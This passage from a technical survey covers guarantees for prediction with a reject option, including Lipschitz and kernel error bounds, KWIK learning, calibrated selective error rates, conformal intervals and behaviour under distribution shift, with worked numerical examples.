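A distance threshold can still give a guarantee if the designer derives it from L. One training input at distance d limits the error of the midpoint to ε + L · d, so a tolerance t is safe wherever some training input lies within

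(t − ε) / L

For t = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, this radius is 0.4, the same as in the two-neighbour rule, and for L = 2 it is 0.2. This kind of rule is more cautious than the envelope because it uses one example at a time and ignores the labels.

The value of L also depends on how the designer measures distance. In feature space, a finite L may not exist, because a network can map two inputs with different outcomes to the same representation.

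### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

*Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023), which studies how fast midpoint predictions converge to the true function when the noise is bounded, recommends setting L above the true constant, because an L that is too low invalidates the guarantee, often with no visible sign. Setting L too high leads to needless rejections.

The usual estimate is the steepest slope between any two training examples:

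L̂ = max over i ≠ j of |yᵢ − yⱼ| / d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In the running example this estimate is 0.96, from the labels at 0 and 0.5. Without noise, the estimate cannot exceed the true constant, which is the largest slope between any two inputs, because the training set contains only some of those inputs. With noise it can be far too high, because noise alone can make the labels of two very close inputs differ by up to 2ε. Calliess therefore subtracts 2ε from each difference in labels before dividing. He tried this with labels that were off by up to 0.5, using a version of the envelope in which the allowed change grows with the square root of distance. The estimate was 128 without the correction and 2.4 with it.

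The corrected estimate is the smallest constant consistent with the data, which makes it a dangerous choice for an error bound. In the running example it is 0.735, calculated from the labels at 2 and 4. With that value the floor and the ceiling coincide at every point between 2 and 4, so the error bound is zero across the whole gap, although the actual error reaches 0.16. Any lower L would put the floor above the ceiling, and this contradiction would show that L was too low, but at 0.735 no such contradiction appears.

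The correction also needs a value for ε. *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (2017) points out that it is generally unclear how to obtain one, and that too large a value makes the predictions doubtful. It instead chooses L by minimising the prediction error on validation data. This helps the predictions but not necessarily the bounds, since the L that gives the most accurate midpoints may well be below the true constant. Calliess proves that predictions with an estimated L approach the true function, up to the noise level, as the training inputs become dense. This result concerns the limit, so it doesn't make the envelope valid for eight examples.

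*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant L cannot be estimated from data unless the sample includes every input, because the function could be steeper between the sampled inputs. A lower confidence limit can be estimated, but it exceeds the true constant more often when the confidence level is reduced.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) estimates the Lipschitz constant L by extrapolating beyond the observed slopes. The method draws many batches of random input pairs, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a distribution with an upper limit (the reverse Weibull) to these maxima. The estimate of L is the fitted limit plus a margin for its standard error. The user chooses the probability that this estimate exceeds the true constant, but that probability is guaranteed only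 as the number of pairs per batch goes to infinity. A statistical test checks the fit, though it would miss a spike too narrow for any sampled pair to hit. The method also assumes outcomes without noise.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of input variables. For uniformly drawn samples, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) derives a worst-case failure probability of at most

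3 · exp(−n · κ · δ^(2p − 1))

where n is the number of samples, p the number of input variables, κ a constant that depends on p, and δ sets how far the estimate may fall short. Halving δ at the same failure probability takes twice as many samples for one input variable and 2,048 times as many for six.

Even a correct L can be of little use if the function has one steep stretch. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make L arbitrarily large even when the function is nearly constant everywhere else. A large L makes the envelope wide everywhere. The paper replaces L with an average over the inputs. This works for analyzing average error, but it cannot limit the error at a particular query, which may lie in the steep stretch.

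### Lipschitz bounds in learned control

Robotics offers a way to get tighter bounds. A learned dynamics model predicts a robot's next state from its current state and the command it receives. Knuth and colleagues bound how fast the *error* of such a model changes, instead of how fast the true dynamics change. If the error changes by at most Lₑ per unit distance, then

error at x ≤ Lₑ · dᵢ + error at xᵢ

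for every training example i. A good model already follows the steep parts of the true function, so Lₑ can be much smaller than L. In a one-dimensional illustration, Lₑ is 0.19, no point of the region is more than 0.36 from a training input, and the largest training error is 0.12, so the model's error is at most 0.19 anywhere in the region.

Knuth and colleagues use this bound to plan a robot's path. They define a trusted domain, which contains everything within a radius r of the training data, and compute a single error bound e for the whole domain. Because the robot may end up as far as e from where the model predicts, the planner only uses states and commands within r − e of a training example. This keeps the robot inside the trusted domain at the next step. A suitable radius exists only if Lₑ is below 1. Otherwise, the error bound grows at least as fast as the radius.

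They compared this planner with one that used the learned model everywhere. In a simulated two-dimensional system with 9,000 training examples, the error bound was 0.215. Across 70 pairs of start and goal, the robot strayed from the plan by at most 0.199 with the new planner, while the other planner's largest deviation averaged 8.7. In simulations of a six-dimensional quadrotor, the bound was 0.134, the worst deviation was about 0.01, and 500 planned flights around obstacles produced no collision. The quadrotor simulations required nine million examples to train the model and another million to estimate Lₑ.

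A bound on each prediction doesn't stop errors from accumulating over many steps. When Knuth and colleagues ran their two-dimensional plans without feedback, the robot left the trusted domain and strayed by 12.8 on average, more than with the ordinary planner. Their guarantee therefore also requires a controller that corrects the deviation at every step, and the proof that such a controller exists uses two more Lipschitz constants. Each of the three estimated constants is high enough with a probability of 97.5%, so the probability that all three are high enough is about 93%.

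*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) replaces the single bound for the whole domain with the smallest value of Lₑ · dᵢ + error at xᵢ for each state, so the planner can favor regions where the model is accurate. Calliess used his envelope method in a controller. In simulations of an F-4 fighter's rolling motion, this controller tracked the desired motion better than those based on Gaussian processes or neural networks, although the experiment tested the method's predictions and not its error bounds.

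### Kernel-based bounds

Kernel methods limit a function's variation in a different way. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two inputs, and the functions that can be built from it form a space known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function in the space has a norm, which is large if the function varies quickly. If the true function has a norm of at most B and the labels are exact, the error of kernel interpolation at x is at most

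B · P(x)

where P(x) depends only on the kernel and the positions of the training inputs, and is zero at the training inputs themselves. B has the role that L has in the envelope, and P(x) replaces distance.

*Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones, 2020) derives bounds of this kind for two standard methods, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, when the labels are noisy. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) gives bounds that are tight even for small datasets. It lists a wrong kernel, an unknown B and large datasets as the remaining difficulties.

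Finding B matters most in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine by trying out settings on the real system. The algorithm accepts only settings for which the bound guarantees a safe result, and its mistakes have physical consequences. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites numerical experiments in which too low a value of B led to significant safety violations. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), it is unclear how to derive B in practice, and no practically relevant example is known of deriving it from realistic prior knowledge. The norm has a clear mathematical meaning, but engineers have no intuition for how large it should be.

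*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* therefore proposes an algorithm called LoSBO, which decides what is safe from a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit alone. Engineers can interpret these more easily than a kernel norm, as the largest rate of change and the largest measurement error. Other papers keep the kernel norm and estimate it. *PACSBO* (2024) does this from data and treats the norm as local, so that a steep region elsewhere doesn't make the algorithm overcautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm, because the fitted function tends to have a smaller norm than the true one. The same paper objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a kernel norm. This seems right, and LoSBO helps much less when the constant has to be estimated from the same data than when it comes from knowledge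 of the machine.

### Answering only where all good fits agree

A designer who cannot limit the rate of change may still be able to specify a family of functions. *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2012) compares f̂, the predictor with the lowest training error in its family, with f*, the member with the lowest expected error under the true distribution. The selector accepts x only if every function in the family that fits the training data nearly as well as f̂ gives nearly the same prediction at x.

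"Nearly as well" has a precise meaning. Let R be the expected squared error and R̂ the average squared error on the training data. Statistical theory supplies a factor σ, slightly above 1, such that with high probability neither R nor R̂ is more than σ times the other for the functions in question. It follows that

R̂(f*) ≤ σ · R(f*) ≤ σ · R(f̂) ≤ σ² · R̂(f̂)

The middle step holds because f* has the lowest expected error in the family. So f* is among the functions whose training error is at most σ² times that of f̂. If all of these functions are within a tolerance t of f̂ at x, then f* is too. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, the prediction is therefore within t of f*(x) at every accepted input, and the acceptance rate is at least

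1 − θ · √((σ² − 1) · (R(f*) + σ · R̂(f̂)))

where θ measures how much of the input space is in dispute among functions close to f*. As the training set grows, σ approaches 1 and, if θ is finite, so does the acceptance rate. The proof requires training examples drawn independently from one distribution, the squared loss, and a convex family, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member.

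The selector can test x with two more fits instead of checking every function in the family. One fit constrains the function to equal f̂(x) + t at x, and the other constrains it to equal f̂(x) − t. If either constrained fit has a training error of at most σ² times the original, a prediction that far away is consistent with the training data, and the selector rejects x.

For linear regression the largest possible disagreement has a closed form. When the training inputs vary in every direction, it simplifies to

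|f*(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ √(S · (σ² − 1) · h(x)), with h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where S is the sum of squared training errors and X is the matrix of training inputs. Only h(x) depends on the query, and h(x) is its leverage, the same statistic that chemists use to define an applicability domain. For a linear model, then, ranking inputs by how much the good fits disagree is the same as ranking them by a support score.

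Wiener and El-Yaniv compared their selector with one that rejects the inputs farthest from their nearest training example. They report results for five datasets, with 30 training examples each. At equal acceptance rates, their selector's accepted predictions were closer to those of f* on all five (they approximated f* by a linear fit to the full dataset). Its test error was clearly lower on four and about the same on the fifth. The test favours leverage, because leverage measures what a linear model fails to learn from few examples, while nearest-neighbour distance doesn't depend on the model.

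The guarantee limits how far a prediction can be from f*, but f* can be wrong. A straight line fitted to the eight points of the running example gives 0.46 at 1.2, where the true value is 0.93. The leverage is only 0.17 there, compared with 0.14 at 3 and 0.97 at 7, so the selector would reject 7 and accept the poor prediction at 1.2. More data from the same ranges would bring the fitted line closer to the best line, but the true relation is a sine, which no straight line can match. If the true relation is linear, it is the same as f*, and the limit holds for every accepted prediction, wherever the query comes from. Only the guaranteed acceptance rate then depends on future inputs resembling the training inputs.

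### "Knows what it knows" learning

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, allow the inputs to arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. They designed this framework, KWIK for short, for learners whose own actions affect which inputs they see next, such as a robot exploring a building. For each input, the learner either gives a prediction or answers "I don't know". After an "I don't know" it observes the outcome, possibly with noise. A KWIK algorithm must satisfy two conditions:

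- with probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it gives during the entire run is within t of the true value
- the number of times it answers "I don't know" stays below a fixed limit, ideally a polynomial in 1/t, 1/δ and the size of the problem

The first condition holds only if the true function belongs to the family of functions the learner considers. The second rules out the trivial solution of never answering.

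One of their examples is a traveller who wants the cheapest route through a network of roads. Three known numbers describe each road, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip, the traveller knows that a road described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and that [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A road described by [0, 1, 1] must then cost 2, because its description is the difference of the other two, although the traveller has never used it. The trip doesn't determine the cost of [0, 0, 1]. Ordinary regression might choose the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit the first trip perfectly but wrongly make the familiar route look cheapest, so the traveller would never try the better one. A KWIK learner outputs "I don't know" for [0, 0, 1], and the traveller can try that road to find out its cost. In this noise-free setting, the learner gives that answer at most once per weight.

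If the family of functions is finite and outcomes are observed exactly, the learner can keep a list of all functions that fit the observations so far. It predicts when they all agree and otherwise answers "I don't know". The outcome observed after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one function, so a learner with a family of N functions gives this answer at most N − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one regular, the troublemaker, is there without another, the peacemaker. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner answers "I don't know" at most 89 times before it can predict every evening correctly. A learner that only memorises past evenings may give that answer 1,024 times, once for each possible group of guests.

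But a learner that must never be wrong can have to answer "I don't know" very often. For rules that require several of n yes-or-no conditions to all be true, a KWIK learner may have to give that answer a number of times that grows exponentially with n, whereas a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

Strehl and Littman's *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a KWIK algorithm for linear regression with noise. They assume the expected outcome is exactly linear in the inputs, and the inputs, outcomes and weights all have known bounds. The algorithm writes the query as a combination of stored inputs, x = Σ qᵢxᵢ, and chooses the coefficients with the smallest norm, ‖q‖ = √(Σ qᵢ²). If the query matches one stored input and nothing else is similar, the norm is 1. If it matches 100 stored inputs, each coefficient can be 1/100, and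 the norm falls to 0.1. A small norm means the prediction averages over many relevant examples, so most of their noise cancels out.

Some directions in the input space may have almost no stored data, which makes these coefficients unreliable. The algorithm treats such directions separately and measures how far the query extends along them. It predicts only if both this distance and the norm of the coefficients are small. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes the outcome and stores the example. When every direction has enough data, the squared norm is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, which is again the leverage.

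With p input variables and a tolerance of t, the learner answers "I don't know" at most on the order of p³/t⁴ times, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten variables and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about ten million before constant factors, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) presents a simpler algorithm with a better bound. Both are worst-case bounds for adversarial inputs, so a learner may need far fewer outcomes in practice.

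In a hospital, a KWIK learner would need a radiologist to read every X-ray it rejects, because it gets new labels only from those readings. If the relation between input and outcome later changes (concept shift), the learner will therefore keep giving its old predictions for the kinds of X-ray it no longer rejects.

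## Error rates guaranteed on average over accepted predictions

Engineers rarely know a Lipschitz constant or a family of functions that contains the true relation. With enough labelled examples they need neither, but the guarantee then covers the accepted predictions only as a group. For example, it may ensure that at most 1% of accepted predictions miss the true value by more than a tolerance t, without identifying which ones. Engineers establish this limit by counting errors on a calibration set. They can accept or reject predictions by applying a threshold to any score, whether it measures support in the training data or the model's uncertainty.

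### Counting errors among accepted calibration cases

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) developed the method for classifiers, whose predictions are either right or wrong. The method also applies to regression if a prediction counts as an error whenever |f(x) − y| > t. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which trains a network to predict and select at the same time, notes that the method works for any selective model.

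Suppose the designer fixes the threshold before looking at the calibration set. The accepted calibration cases are then independent draws from the distribution of accepted inputs, so the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution. If n accepted cases contain e errors, the upper bound b on the true error rate solves

Σ (j = 0 to e) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If the true error rate were b, a result as good as the observed one would have a probability of only δ. The bound therefore holds with confidence 1 − δ. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence this gives:

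| Accepted cases | Errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001% |

Establishing an error bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 accepted cases without an error. A radiologist who labels 100 X-rays a day would need more than eight years to label that many, and one wrong prediction among them would raise the bound to 1.6 in 100,000.

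The bound holds even for a bad score, but if the score ranks inputs at random, rejecting more of them does not bring the error rate closer to the target.

### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Designers usually want the highest acceptance rate that still meets a target error rate, so they try many thresholds. Some thresholds will perform better on the calibration set than on new data, and choosing the one with the best calibration results makes it more likely that the designer picks one of these.

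Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to limit the number of thresholds they test. Their algorithm sorts the calibration cases by score and computes the bound for a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, the next threshold accepts more cases; otherwise, it accepts fewer. The search takes k steps, where k is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the calibration set, rounded up. Each step uses δ/k instead of δ, so the probability that any of the k bounds fails is at most δ.

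For a calibration set of 1,000 cases, k is 10. With this correction, 300 accepted cases without an error give a bound of 1.75% instead of 0.99%, and a bound of 1% requires 528 error-free accepted cases. A bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 600,000. The designer can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and computing the bound on another.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images. They used about 5,000 calibration images and a confidence level of 99.9%. For a target error rate of 1%, the selector accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. For a target of 2%, the selector accepted 84.7%, and the network misclassified 1.49% of those.

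*LEC* (2025), which selects answers from language models, uses a rule that needs far fewer cases. It tries every calibration score as a threshold and allows those for which

errors among accepted cases + 1 < α × number of accepted cases

where α is the target error rate. For a target of 1%, just over 100 accepted cases without an error are enough. The price is a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets. An unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold with a higher error rate, and nothing limits how often this happens to the 5% of Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound.

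### Limiting the size of errors

Counting misses treats an error just above the tolerance like an enormous one. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, control the average of any loss L that lies between 0 and 1, such as a squared error divided by its largest possible value. They distinguish two averages:

- the marginal deployment risk, which averages over all inputs and counts a rejected input as zero loss
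- the selective deployment risk, which averages over the accepted inputs in a batch

The marginal and selective risks differ greatly when the system rejects most inputs. If it accepts 10% of them and has a marginal risk of 1%, up to 10% of the accepted predictions can be wrong. A hospital with a fixed limit on total error might choose the marginal risk, whereas a doctor who acts on individual predictions needs the selective one. However, a batch with no accepted inputs counts as zero in the selective risk, so a system that accepts something in only one batch out of ten can have a selective risk of 1% and still average a 10% error rate on accepted predictions in the batches where it answers.

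To control the marginal risk, the method computes a non-negative number e for each new input from the calibration losses, without using the new input's own L, such that the mean of L · e is at most 1. It accepts the input if e ≥ 1/α. On accepted inputs α · e is at least 1, so L is at most α · L · e, and the marginal risk is at most α. The method assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and test cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

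*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) suggests conformal risk control as another link between calibration and rejection. This technique tunes one setting until the expected loss is at most α, and it requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the setting changes. The loss "accepted and wrong" meets this requirement because loosening the threshold can only add such cases, but the error rate among accepted predictions does not, because it can rise or fall as the threshold loosens.

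These guarantees can be used to label data, with accepted predictions replacing human labels. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) extends such a method to regression by counting a prediction as an error when its loss exceeds a tolerance. It tests the method on sentiment scores from GPT-4o and protein structures from AlphaFold.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction can also give each prediction an interval. In the simplest version, the designer sorts the absolute errors on n calibration cases. The interval for a new input is f(x) ± q, where q is the k-th smallest error and k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The error on the new input is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error.

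These intervals all have the same width, so they give no reason to reject one input rather than another. Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Conformalized Selective Regression*, therefore start from a model that predicts a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) for each input. The conformal step shifts both limits outwards by the same amount q (or inwards, if q is negative), so that the intervals reach the desired interval coverage. Their width is

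W(x) = u(x) − l(x) + 2q

and the system rejects an input if W(x) is at or above a threshold.

Sokol and colleagues compared this rule with two others, including the nearest-neighbour variance rule of Denis and colleagues, using the same predictions for all three. With boosted decision trees on an insurance dataset, at an acceptance rate of 80%, the normalised squared error was 0.157 with their rule and 0.204 with the variance rule. Their rule was also the best of the three on 20 of 25 further datasets. The conformal step adds the same 2q to every width, so it doesn't change the order of the inputs or the selective risk at any acceptance rate. The advantage must therefore come from the model that predicts the limits.

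*From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions* (2024) gives a different reason to prefer interval length to estimated variance. In its experiments, the estimated variance was frequently too small, while the interval length was often an upper bound on the true standard deviation. A selector that uses the length therefore tends to reject too many predictions rather than too few.

### Interval coverage after selection

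The 90% coverage of a conformal interval is an average over all inputs, so it may not hold for the accepted ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intervals miss the true value, and the selector accepts 500 inputs, including 80 of the misses. Then only 84% of the accepted intervals contain the true value. In the worst case, the selector accepts all 100 misses and coverage falls to 80%. More generally, the expected share of misses can rise from α over all inputs to as much as α divided by the acceptance rate over accepted inputs.

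This is a realistic problem for a selector that accepts narrow intervals, since Rubi and Katz found that the intervals that missed the true value tended to be narrow. Bai and Jin point out that the method of Sokol and colleagues does not validly control errors among the selected cases.

To correct this, the designer applies the selector to the calibration set, discards the rejected cases and computes q from the rest. If 500 of 1,000 calibration cases remain, q for 90% intervals is the 451st smallest of their errors. As long as the designer fixed the selector beforehand, accepted calibration cases and accepted new inputs are exchangeable, so the original argument still applies.

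A cruder remedy is to widen all intervals in advance. If the system accepts half the inputs, 95% intervals limit the expected share of misses among accepted inputs to 10%. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) compared both remedies with ordinary conformal intervals in simulations with ten input variables. Calibrating on selected cases kept the share of misses close to the target and gave narrower intervals.

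*Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (Feng, Sondhi and colleagues, 2019) leaves a model's prediction intervals unchanged and estimates their coverage among accepted inputs as the share of accepted validation cases whose interval contains the outcome. The confidence interval for this estimate assumes a large sample. The method is useful when a hospital has bought a model and can't change it.

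Calibration alone doesn't improve which inputs the system accepts. Rubi and Katz train two selectors together with the interval model. One recognises inputs whose interval will miss the true value, and the other recognises inputs whose point prediction lies far from the true value within the interval. The system answers only if both accept. If each accepts 85% of inputs, they jointly accept at least 70%, and training penalises lower acceptance rates. On all 18 tabular datasets, a learned selector gave a better interval score than rejecting wide intervals, and it closed a median of 87% of the gap to the best possible selection. The thresholds control only the acceptance rate, so a guaranteed error rate still requires a separate calibration set.

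Discarding rejected cases makes the calibration set smaller, which matters because the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With nine calibration cases and a target of 90%, q is the largest of the nine errors. Coverage then averages 90%, but the probability that all nine errors are among the smallest 80% of possible errors is 0.8⁹, or 13%. When this happens, the intervals contain fewer than 80% of outcomes for as long as the system is in use. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe this problem for models of aircraft, where some regions of the airframe have few data. They replace the average guarantee with one for the single predictor that the engineer will use.

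### Convergence of nearest-neighbour rejection

Calibration gives a valid error rate for whatever selector the designer has, but it doesn't show how close that selector is to the best one. Denis and colleagues study this question for the conditional-variance rule with estimates in place of the true mean m(x) and variance σ²(x). They split the excess cost, compared with the optimal rule at the same threshold λ, into two parts:

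- the regret (m(x) − f(x))², averaged over inputs the system accepts
- the gap |σ²(x) − λ|, averaged over inputs on which the system and the optimal rule decide differently

Inputs outside the set count as zero in both averages. Wrong decisions do relatively little harm, because the estimated variance is usually on the wrong side of λ only when the true variance is close to λ.

For nearest-neighbour estimates from n examples with p input variables, the regret shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(p+2)). The loss from wrong decisions shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1+γ)/(p+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Here γ describes how rarely the true variance is close to λ, in that the share of inputs whose variance is within s of λ is at most proportional to s^γ. With γ = 1, both shrink at about the same rate, and halving them takes 2.8 times as many examples for one input variable and 64 times as many for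 ten.

These rates hold when m and σ² have finite Lipschitz constants and, as before, the data have no gaps. Controlling the rejection rate requires much weaker assumptions. Denis and colleagues set the threshold with N additional unlabeled inputs, and the rejection rate then differs from its target by an amount proportional to 1/√N, regardless of the number of input variables.

Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, prove the same result about the rejection rate for models that predict a whole distribution of outcomes. Their selector rejects inputs whose predicted distribution has high entropy, which they define using a common score for weather forecasts. For a normal distribution, this entropy is the standard deviation divided by √π, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the variance rule.

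### A test that combines variance and density

The variance rule fails in empty regions because the variance estimate there is based on almost no data. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (Noskov, Fishkov and Panov, 2023) accounts for this with a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the variance at x is at least λ, and the system accepts x only if the data provide enough evidence against this hypothesis.

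Their estimates of the mean and variance are weighted averages over the training examples, with weights that fall with distance. For one input variable and Gaussian weights, the test accepts x if

estimated variance ≤ λ · (1 − z · √(√2 / K(x)))

where K(x) is the kernel mass, one of the support scores described earlier. The constant z depends on the chance β of accepting an input whose variance is exactly λ: it is 0.84 for β = 20% and 1.64 for β = 5%. When K(x) is small, the right-hand side is negative. A variance can't be negative, so the system rejects x whatever the estimate.

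For the running example, let h = 0.4, λ = 0.25 and β = 20%:

| Query | Kernel mass | Estimated variance | Variance rule | Highest variance the test allows | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.00 | 0.027 | accept | 0.073 | accept |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.70 | reject | below 0 | reject |
| 7 | 0.000004 | 0.0000004 | accept | below 0 | reject |

At 7, nearly all the weight falls on the single example at 5. One example has no spread, so the estimated variance is almost zero and the variance rule accepts a prediction that is off by 1.62. The test rejects this prediction for lack of data. With β = 5%, the test requires a kernel mass above 3.8 and also rejects the prediction at 1.2, because two nearby examples are weak evidence about a variance. The full algorithm adds a separate minimum density, which the proofs require.

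Noskov and colleagues bound the excess risk at each input separately, averaged over possible training sets. The excess risk shrinks exponentially with the amount of nearby data where the true variance is well above λ and, apart from a term that depends on h, roughly in inverse proportion to that amount where the variance is below λ. The proofs assume that the mean, variance and density change smoothly, and that x is not too close to the edge of the data. Setting β = 50% makes z zero, which recovers the variance rule. Lower values of β make the system reject more predictions that would have been good, which suits applications where a bad prediction does more harm than a missing one.

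Feng and colleagues reach a similar rule by changing how they train the selector. Their training loss includes a cost c for each rejected example and a penalty v for each unit of volume in the accepted part of the input space. With unlimited data, the best selector accepts x only if

expected loss at x < c − v / density at x

A prediction in a region with few examples must therefore be better than one elsewhere to be accepted. If the loss is never negative, the selector rejects every prediction where the density is at or below v/c.

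### Why a guarantee for every input needs assumptions

The calibration methods need no assumption about the shape of the function, but their guarantees hold only on average. Feng and colleagues warn that interval coverage at a particular input can differ greatly from the average over accepted inputs.

No method can remove this limitation without further assumptions. Suppose a selector accepts x after training on 1,000 examples, and that the outcomes then change by a huge amount in a small region around x that contains one input in a million. The probability that none of the 1,000 examples comes from this region is 99.9%, so the training data will almost always be the same with or without the change. The selector will then accept x in both cases, with the same prediction, which can be right in only one of them. A selector that had to be right at x with high probability under every possible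 data distribution would therefore almost never accept x. The only exceptions are inputs that recur exactly, such as a machine setting that engineers test many times. Assumed limits on Lipschitz constants or kernel norms give error bounds for individual inputs because they rule out such sudden changes.

A compromise is to guarantee the error rate within groups that the designer must define in advance, such as age bands in a hospital. To show with 95% confidence that one group's error rate is at most 1%, the designer needs 300 accepted cases from that group without an error. If there are ten groups and all the bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs 528 such cases, or 5,280 in total.

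### When the inputs change

Calibration cases provide little information about inputs that are rare among them. Suppose 0.5% of the accepted X-rays come from an old machine, and the model is wrong on all of these and right on all others. There is a 22% chance that 300 accepted calibration cases include no image from the old machine. The 1% bound is still correct in that case, because the true error rate is 0.5%. But at a clinic where the old machine produces 20% of the accepted images, the error rate is 20%.

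This is covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the relation between image and bone age stays the same. Bai and Jin extend their method to this situation. The usual correction weights each calibration case by how much more or less common such inputs are in the new setting. Images from the old machine would count 40 times and the others about 0.8 times. But the designer has to know or estimate these weights, and weighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no images from the old machine. Support-based rejection can help in that case by declining inputs that have no similar calibration cases. None of these corrections applies to concept shift, because the old labels are wrong for the new setting.

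### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for test inputs from any source, including inputs that an adversary picks after seeing the trained model. The guarantee requires binary labels, a true labelling rule that is the same in training and testing and belongs to a known family of limited complexity, and a selector that sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides. It does not require training and test inputs to be similar.

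The batch is necessary because an adversary who finds a single wrong prediction can submit that input repeatedly. Suppose the label is 1 inside some unknown interval on a line and 0 outside it, and all training examples have the label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between the training inputs. The learner rejects all test inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them, and predicts 0 for the rest. Only the gap that contains the interval can have wrong predictions, so at most k predictions are wrong.

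For other families of classifiers, their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then searches the family for another classifier that agrees with the first on nearly all training inputs but disagrees on many of the test inputs still accepted. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. Rejectron resembles Wiener and El-Yaniv's selector, which also rejects an input when classifiers that fit the training data well disagree on it.

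The theorem limits the sum of two rates: the share of *test* inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, and the share of *training-type* inputs that it rejects. Ignoring logarithmic factors, both shrink like √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the family. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is about 1%. Without shift, ordinary learning reaches d/n, or 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower √(d/n) rate is unavoidable under shift.

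No such limit exists for rejections among the test inputs, since a learner should reject all of them if they are different enough from the training data. The rejection rate on test inputs is at most the rate on inputs from the training distribution plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In one experiment, the classifier trained on handwritten lower-case letters and then received a mixture of lower and upper case. A simpler variant of the algorithm, which doesn't use the training labels, rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on what it accepted.

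The result is less favourable if no rule in the family is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates sum to less than the order of √η, which is around 10% for η = 1%. Measurement noise and imperfect models are normal in regression, so a regression version with a tolerance would probably have a similar limit.

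Needing a batch also limits where the method is useful. A laboratory can process a day's scans together, but a robot has to act on each input as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that systems that must answer immediately can run the selector later, for example once a day, to flag earlier predictions for inspection.

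## Uncertainty from ensembles, dropout and Bayesian neural networks

A designer can calibrate a rejection threshold for any score, including one that needs no stored training data. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks provide such scores. They make several predictions for the same input and measure how much these differ:

| Method | What the designer trains and stores | Work per prediction | Rejection score |
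|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M separate networks | one pass through each network | variance of the members' predictions |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one network | S passes, each with randomly chosen units switched off | variance across passes |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | one network with a mean and a variance for every weight | S passes, each with newly drawn weights | variance across passes |

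None of these scores uses the distance to the training data, so in a region with no training data they rise only if the predictions happen to spread out. A neighbour count is zero there by definition.

### How an ensemble's variance splits

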